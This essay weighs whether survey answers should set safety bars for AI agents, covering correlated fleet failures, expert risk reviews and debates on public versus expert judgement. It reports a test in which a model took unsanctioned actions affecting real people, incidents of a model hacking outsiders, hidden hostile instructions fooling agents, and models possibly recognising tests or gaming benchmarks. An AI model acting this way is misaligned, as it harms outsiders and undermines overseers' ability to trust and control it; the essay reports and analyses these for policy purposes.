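Survey answers shouldn't set a numerical safety bar for AI agents, because a multiple such as "four to five times as safe" has no stable meaning for a system that does many different jobs and runs as thousands or millions of copies. But the people exposed to agents have a good claim to a say in the bar, and surveys can help by showing which harms they mind most and which actions they want to approve in advance.

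### Why the ratio doesn't carry over from cars

A robotaxi does one job, and its crashes are recorded. Human drivers have done the same job for trillions of miles, so an analyst can compare the two crash rates. An AI agent may sort invoices and negotiate with a supplier on the same day, and nobody keeps a national record of the mistakes human assistants make at either task.

Even with such a record, the ratio would depend on the mix of tasks the agent handles. Suppose human bookkeepers misjudge 2% of both routine and fraudulent invoices, while an agent misjudges 0.2% of routine ones and 20% of fraudulent ones. In a company where 5% of invoices are fraudulent, the agent's safety ratio is 1.7. In an investigations team where half are fraudulent, the ratio is about 0.2, meaning the agent makes five times as many mistakes as the bookkeepers.

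Mistakes also differ in kind. The Swedish medical survey covered only two kinds, missed cases and unnecessary referrals, and people set very different limits on them. An agent can order the wrong groceries, delete a file or forward a confidential medical letter to a stranger. The user can return the groceries and restore the file from a backup, but can't undo the disclosure. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks one agent makes 100 wrong orders, while another makes 20 wrong orders and forwards one letter. The second agent is almost five times as safe if every mistake counts equally, but it does more than twice as much harm if people mind the letter as much as 200 wrong orders.

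Even deciding what counts as a failure can be hard. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Because there were so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

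The rate doesn't apply to everyday use, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. To get a safety ratio, someone would have to give human security testers the same exercise and count how many strayed outside it.

People also disagree about whether to blame the model or the test setup for such incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticism of Anthropic's letter to Congress, which attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Road statistics avoid this problem because they include crashes regardless of cause.

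Agents that read email and web pages will face deliberate attacks, which are rare for drivers. Anyone can hide instructions in the text an agent reads. Suppose one hostile message in 10,000 fools a particular agent. A laboratory that tries 5,000 such messages has a 61% chance of finding none that work. An attacker can keep trying until one works, then send that message to every copy of the agent. A regulator can therefore learn little about this danger from the average failure rate.

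### A million copies

Suppose two fleets each have a million agents, and each agent does one task a day. In the first fleet, every agent has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. In the second, the agents share a flaw, and each day there is a 1% chance that they all fail; otherwise none do. Both fleets average 10,000 failures a day. The operators can undo up to 20,000 failures a day at $100 each, and every failure beyond that does $10,000 of damage.

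| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| average failures a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| failures on a typical day | 9,800 to 10,200 | 0 |
| failures on the worst of 1,000 days | about 10,300 | 1,000,000 |
| chance that a 50-day trial shows no failures | practically zero | 61% |
| average cost a day | $1 million | $98 million |

A user's own agent is equally likely to fail in either fleet, so a survey respondent who accepts a 1% error rate has accepted either one. Yet the second fleet does 98 times as much damage on average, because its failures happen together and overwhelm the people who repair them. If each failure did the same damage regardless of how many happened at once, the average damage would be equal.

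The second fleet's average cost would match the first's only if the chance of a shared failure fell to about one in 9,800 a day. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 29,400 days, or 80 years, without a failure, by the rule used earlier for death-free miles. Running more copies wouldn't shorten the wait, because they would all fail on the same day. A regulator could instead limit how many agents can fail together, for example by requiring operators to try each update on 10,000 agents before releasing it to the rest.

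Real fleets fall between these extremes. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the daily total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 100 failures to about 10,000. At that correlation, one day's results from a million agents give no better an estimate of the average failure rate than results from 100 independent ones.

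Human drivers fail almost independently, since one driver falling asleep doesn't make others fall asleep. Robotaxis share software, so their failures are already correlated to some extent. None of the driving or medical surveys described earlier asked people to choose between scattered failures and rare simultaneous ones, so a regulator can't use their ratios to decide how much stricter to be about simultaneous failures.

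### How well can experts measure the risk?

A bar is useful only if someone can tell whether an agent has met it. For catastrophic risks from the most capable models, even specialists are unsure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged that as of July there was a low risk of the company's models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment).

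METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as their best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

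Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions during the publication review.

Much of Anthropic's case is a chain of probabilities expressed in words. Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 75% chance that the safeguards work, while another takes them to mean 10% and 50%. The first reader would put the chance of a misaligned model with inadequate safeguards at 0.25%, and the second at 5%, 20 times as high. A regulator who demanded a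 fivefold improvement couldn't tell from such phrases whether a company had achieved it. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers saw extensive confidential data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. So even when a company writes a threshold for its own models, people with extensive access to its data can remain unsure whether a model has crossed it.

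Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

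Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to do well on benchmarks. Cotra wants investigators to publish far more concrete evidence so that outside scientists can judge for themselves and the industry can develop shared standards.

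This uncertainty about catastrophic risk means that nobody can yet check whether the most powerful agents are "as safe as aviation" or "five times safer than a human", whatever the public wants. A company can, however, measure quite precisely how often an agent books the wrong flight in ordinary use.

### The case for following public answers

People who bear a risk usually deserve some say in it. If someone lets an agent order their groceries and it orders the wrong amount, they bear the consequences of their own choice, and a public rule is hardly necessary. But an agent that handles a hospital's records can harm patients who never chose it, as can an agent that attacks computer networks, whose victims may never hear of it. Consent matters most in those cases, but a survey of only the agent's users wouldn't show whether the other people at risk accept it.

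Experts can also overlook values. Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that ordinary people sometimes lack information about hazards but have a richer idea of risk than experts, because they consider more than expected deaths. An expert who counts only expected failures would rate the two fleets of a million agents as equally safe. In that example, someone who dreads catastrophe would rightly prefer the first fleet.

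Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews influence experts' assessments of risk as well as the public's. In their view, "a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing" popular perceptions as errors. Choosing how much danger to accept in exchange for faster medical research, for example, requires a judgment about what matters, and knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to make that judgment for everyone else.

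Incentives make this argument stronger for AI. Cotra points out that people outside AI companies could suffer from a catastrophic loss of control but stand to gain much less than employees do from moving quickly. Cotra expects standards would balance safety and speed very differently if outsiders helped write them.

Legitimacy is another reason to consider survey answers. A company that chooses its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's August report, for example, describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The change may have been sensible, but voters can't remove the people who made it. If a legislature sets the threshold, the losing side at least had a vote and can try again.

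A survey is not a form of consent, because a thousand respondents can't agree to a risk on behalf of a country, and those in the minority haven't agreed to it at all. Respondents also don't hear opposing arguments or have to live with the result. The case for public influence on deployment bars is therefore stronger than the case for setting them at the average survey answer.

### The case against

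The economist Paul Portney posed the problem in a 1992 essay, "Trouble in Happyville". All 1,000 adults in a town believe that a natural contaminant in their drinking water may cause cancer, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors find no sign that it causes cancer and would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The town's environmental director has explained this repeatedly, but the residents don't believe it. Portney asks whether the director should install a treatment system.

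The residents would be spending their own money, and their relief would be a real benefit even if there is no danger. But the $1 million a year could instead buy something that saves lives, such as a better ambulance service.

Portney's story makes it easier to argue both for following the residents and for following the experts. Everyone in town agrees and nobody else pays, so the director can follow the residents without harming outsiders. The experts agree with one another, so the director knows that the residents' fear is mistaken. The public is divided over AI agents, however, and a strict bar also affects people who would have benefited from them. Experts are also divided about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

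Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice, wanted to leave such decisions largely to experts. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described a lawsuit over a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. A further cleanup, costing about $9.3 million, would have raised that to 245 days.

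Breyer blamed a cycle in which public alarm, reactions in Congress and uncertain science drove regulators to spend heavily on small risks while neglecting larger ones. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, who could compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save the most lives. For AI, such a group would need evidence that companies now keep confidential. It would also have trouble finding experts without ties to the industry.

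Misplaced fear can kill people. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Those travelers chose for themselves, but a government that acts on the same kind of fear imposes the consequences on everyone.

Cass Sunstein (2006) writes in *Misfearing* that people are sometimes afraid when there is little danger and sometimes neglect serious risks because they rely on mental shortcuts. He calls this "misfearing" and favors cost-benefit analysis by experts as a correction.

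The second half of this definition matters for agents. If people judge danger by the examples that come easily to mind, they may demand near perfection from robotaxis after a widely reported crash and ask too little of agents that haven't yet caused a memorable disaster. In the chatbot experiments described earlier, most people accepted confident wrong answers. Sunstein's argument therefore doesn't imply that experts would set a lower bar for agents than the public would.

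### Can we keep the values and correct the mistakes?

A natural compromise is to respect people's values but correct their factual mistakes. If someone wants an agent to be ten times as accurate as a human assistant because they think assistants almost never make mistakes, a regulator can use the real error rate instead. If they want the agent to ask before spending their money, the regulator can accept that preference as it is.

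It is hard to separate people's values from their factual beliefs, because values affect which facts people believe. In an experiment that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2017, people read a small table of results from an invented study and had to work out what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers were more likely to get it right, whatever their politics. When the same kind of table was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped a great deal if the correct answer suited a person's politics, but very little if it didn't.

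If the same thing happens with AI, giving people more information won't reliably correct their mistakes, and those who reason best may become the most divided. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil concluded that expert cost-benefit analysis separates the law from popular ideas of a good society. They concede that this separation may also be the best argument for such analysis, since it keeps divisive cultural conflicts out of the law. They leave open how to design procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews. Sunstein replies that these cultural differences are themselves a product of limited rationality, partly because people pick up their beliefs from those around them.

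Sunstein has a point, because a false belief is still a factual mistake even when someone's values led them to it. A person who distrusts big companies may wrongly conclude that a particular agent leaks data. A regulator can respect the distrust, for example by requiring independent audits, without treating the leak as real.

The compromise has a further problem with catastrophic risks from agents, because there is no agreed figure to replace a respondent's guess. A researcher can correct people's beliefs about robotaxis by showing them the crash records, but nobody has an equivalent record of AI catastrophes. A researcher who presented one company's estimate as the truth would be asking people to adopt that company's judgment.

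One way around this is to ask people what they would want under several assumptions about the risk. A researcher could tell random groups that an agent has a one in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million chance of disabling a city's power supply, then ask each group whether it would allow the agent's release. The differences between the groups would show how people respond to risk, whatever they believe about the actual danger. But the results would be a rough guide at best, because respondents may not believe the stated chance, and the driving surveys found that people react weakly to changes in very small probabilities.

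### When a lower death toll isn't enough

People can object to a machine with a good average record without being mistaken about that record. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers and US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that all 10,000 victims are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject the cars and thinks it would have good reason to.

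In a second example, robotaxi passengers face no risk, but pedestrian deaths triple. Since 7,522 pedestrians were killed in 2022, that would mean about 15,000 more pedestrian deaths a year but 17,000 fewer deaths overall. If the passengers are mostly rich and the pedestrians mostly poor, the lower total doesn't show that danger has shifted from the rich to the poor.

Koopman calls such patterns risk hot spots and proposes several minimum requirements in place of a single score. On average, a car should do no more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles. It should also avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, and not substantially increase the danger to any identifiable group. A very good result on one requirement can't make up for failing another, but Koopman sees no reason to hold back a car that meets them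 all until it is perfect. The average safety ratio therefore needs to be only 1, much lower than most survey respondents ask for.

Requirements like these can lead to more deaths. In the crosswalk example, taking the cars off the road for a month to fix the flaw would spare about 830 children, but human drivers would kill about 3,300 people in that time. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would leave the cars running during the repair. Koopman accepts that meeting the other requirements might mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. Different numbers might persuade people who are unsure to support a pause, since it would cause very few extra deaths if the cars were only slightly safer than human drivers or the repair took an hour.

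Koopman is partly predicting what the public will accept, and public anger alone doesn't prove a policy wrong. But the unequal distribution of risk would matter even if nobody noticed it.

His approach suits agents better than a single multiple does. A regulator could require that an agent's average errors be no worse than those of the people it replaces, that it not shift harm onto people who never chose to use it, and that it take no irreversible action without approval. The regulator could also limit how many copies may fail together, because average errors don't measure that risk.

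Koopman also describes a fleet in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Such a fleet may have no particular defect to repair, but it makes the roads more dangerous, because real 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers and soon improve. Similarly, an employer might tolerate one careless junior assistant but not a million identical ones.

### Could machines deserve a lower standard?

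What philosophers call the double-standard debate is about whether AI should meet different standards from humans, and it began with transparency. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from AI than from human decision-makers can be unjustified, since people often can't explain their own decisions accurately either. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021, defending a higher standard for algorithms.

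Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) extend the debate to accuracy in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*. They argue that speed and cost can sometimes make a medical AI acceptable even if it is less accurate than a doctor.

They use sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as their example of speed. They cite evidence that each hour of delayed treatment raises the risk of death by roughly 8%, and that a system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes clinically apparent. They then imagine 100 patients, for whom doctors make 10 mistakes and the AI makes 20, with twice as many missed cases and twice as many false alarms.

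| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| missed cases | 5 | 10 |
| false alarms | 5 | 10 |
| deaths among missed cases | 5 | 10 |
| deaths because the diagnosis came too late | 10 | 0 |
| total deaths | 15 | 10 |

(The paper describes all 100 patients as having sepsis, but the false alarms make sense only if some of them don't.)

The less accurate AI saves five lives. Mainz and colleagues say this argument works when delay is very harmful and unnecessary treatment does little harm. Antibiotics and fluids, the usual treatment for sepsis, are fairly safe for an individual patient, though overusing antibiotics can spread resistance.

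This example shows that accuracy can be the wrong thing to measure. It doesn't really support a lower safety standard, because the AI meets a higher one if we count deaths. If the Swedish patients who wanted no missed emergencies had been offered this AI, they would have had to reject it even though fewer patients would die.

The argument about cost is more controversial because it allows worse care for some patients. Suppose a clinic can afford to have doctors screen 10,000 people for a disease that affects 1% of them, and the doctors detect 90 of the 100 cases. An AI detects only 80% of cases but costs half as much, so the clinic can screen 20,000 people and find 160 cases. That is 70 more than the doctors would find, but ten fewer people are diagnosed among the original 10,000.

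Utilitarians can accept that exchange, while others will want to know whether the ten have a complaint. Mainz and colleagues don't take a side. They note that many non-utilitarians would object if a hospital missed more stomach cancers to pay for slightly better care of broken ankles, even if total welfare rose. They require that the savings produce a net medical benefit elsewhere, and their argument is compatible with patients being owed a minimum level of accuracy.

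For agents, the most useful part of their argument may be the human baseline. They compare the AI with the best human reasonably available, who may not be the best in the profession. Someone who can't afford an accountant may have to choose between using an agent and filling in a tax form alone. Requiring the agent to be five times as accurate as an accountant would leave that person with no help, although an agent half as accurate as an accountant might still do better than the person would alone.

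An AI agent can deserve a more lenient standard than a human for ordinary mistakes, such as an error in one user's tax return, and a stricter one for mistakes that all its copies make together. If a shared flaw gives a million people the same wrong tax advice, the tax office may be unable to handle the corrections.

### What surveys can still be used for

Letting survey respondents veto deployment would be the strongest use of their answers and the hardest to defend. In the YouGov poll from May 2026, 51% of Americans opposed driverless taxis where they lived. If such opposition had kept Waymo's cars off the road between 2021 and 2024, and human drivers had covered the same 50 million miles, there would have been about 60 more injury crashes, based on figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

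A veto makes more sense when the harm would be irreversible, nobody could opt out, and little would be lost by waiting. Even then, a legislature or a referendum should decide, because people would have time to hear the arguments and would know that their vote counted. A poll can show whether it is worth holding that vote.

Regulators could treat survey answers as one input among several, but officials could then cite only the answers they agree with. Requiring officials to explain in public why they chose a lower bar than most respondents wanted would make this harder. The British government gave such reasons when it kept its "careful and competent" standard for self-driving vehicles.

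Surveys might also help to forecast a backlash. Researchers could describe a specific incident, such as an agent emptying a pensioner's bank account, and ask random groups whether they would stop using the agent, want the company fined or want all such agents suspended. They could then compare the answers with what people do after a real incident. A general question about thresholds is a poor way to forecast a backlash, since people answer it before anything has gone wrong. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't be a reason for a regulator to give in to the anger, but it could justify releasing an agent more slowly if a backlash would otherwise end a service that does more good than harm.

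The most promising use of these surveys is to find out which harms matter most to people. Respondents can say whether a leaked medical letter is worse than a lost day's work, or whether an agent should ask before it sends money, without knowing how often human assistants make mistakes. These answers also depend less on the numbers printed in the question than answers about acceptable error rates do. Officials could use them to decide which actions need approval and which mistakes testers should look for first. They could then set the permitted error rates using evidence about what agents can do and what would be lost through delay.

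A survey like this should include people who don't use agents but may receive emails from them or have their records handled by them. Users may care most about interruptions, while non-users may care most about privacy. The survey also needs a written list of harms, because respondents are unlikely to think of a million agents failing at once on their own. Engineers would have to describe that failure before asking respondents how it compares with one agent's mistakes.
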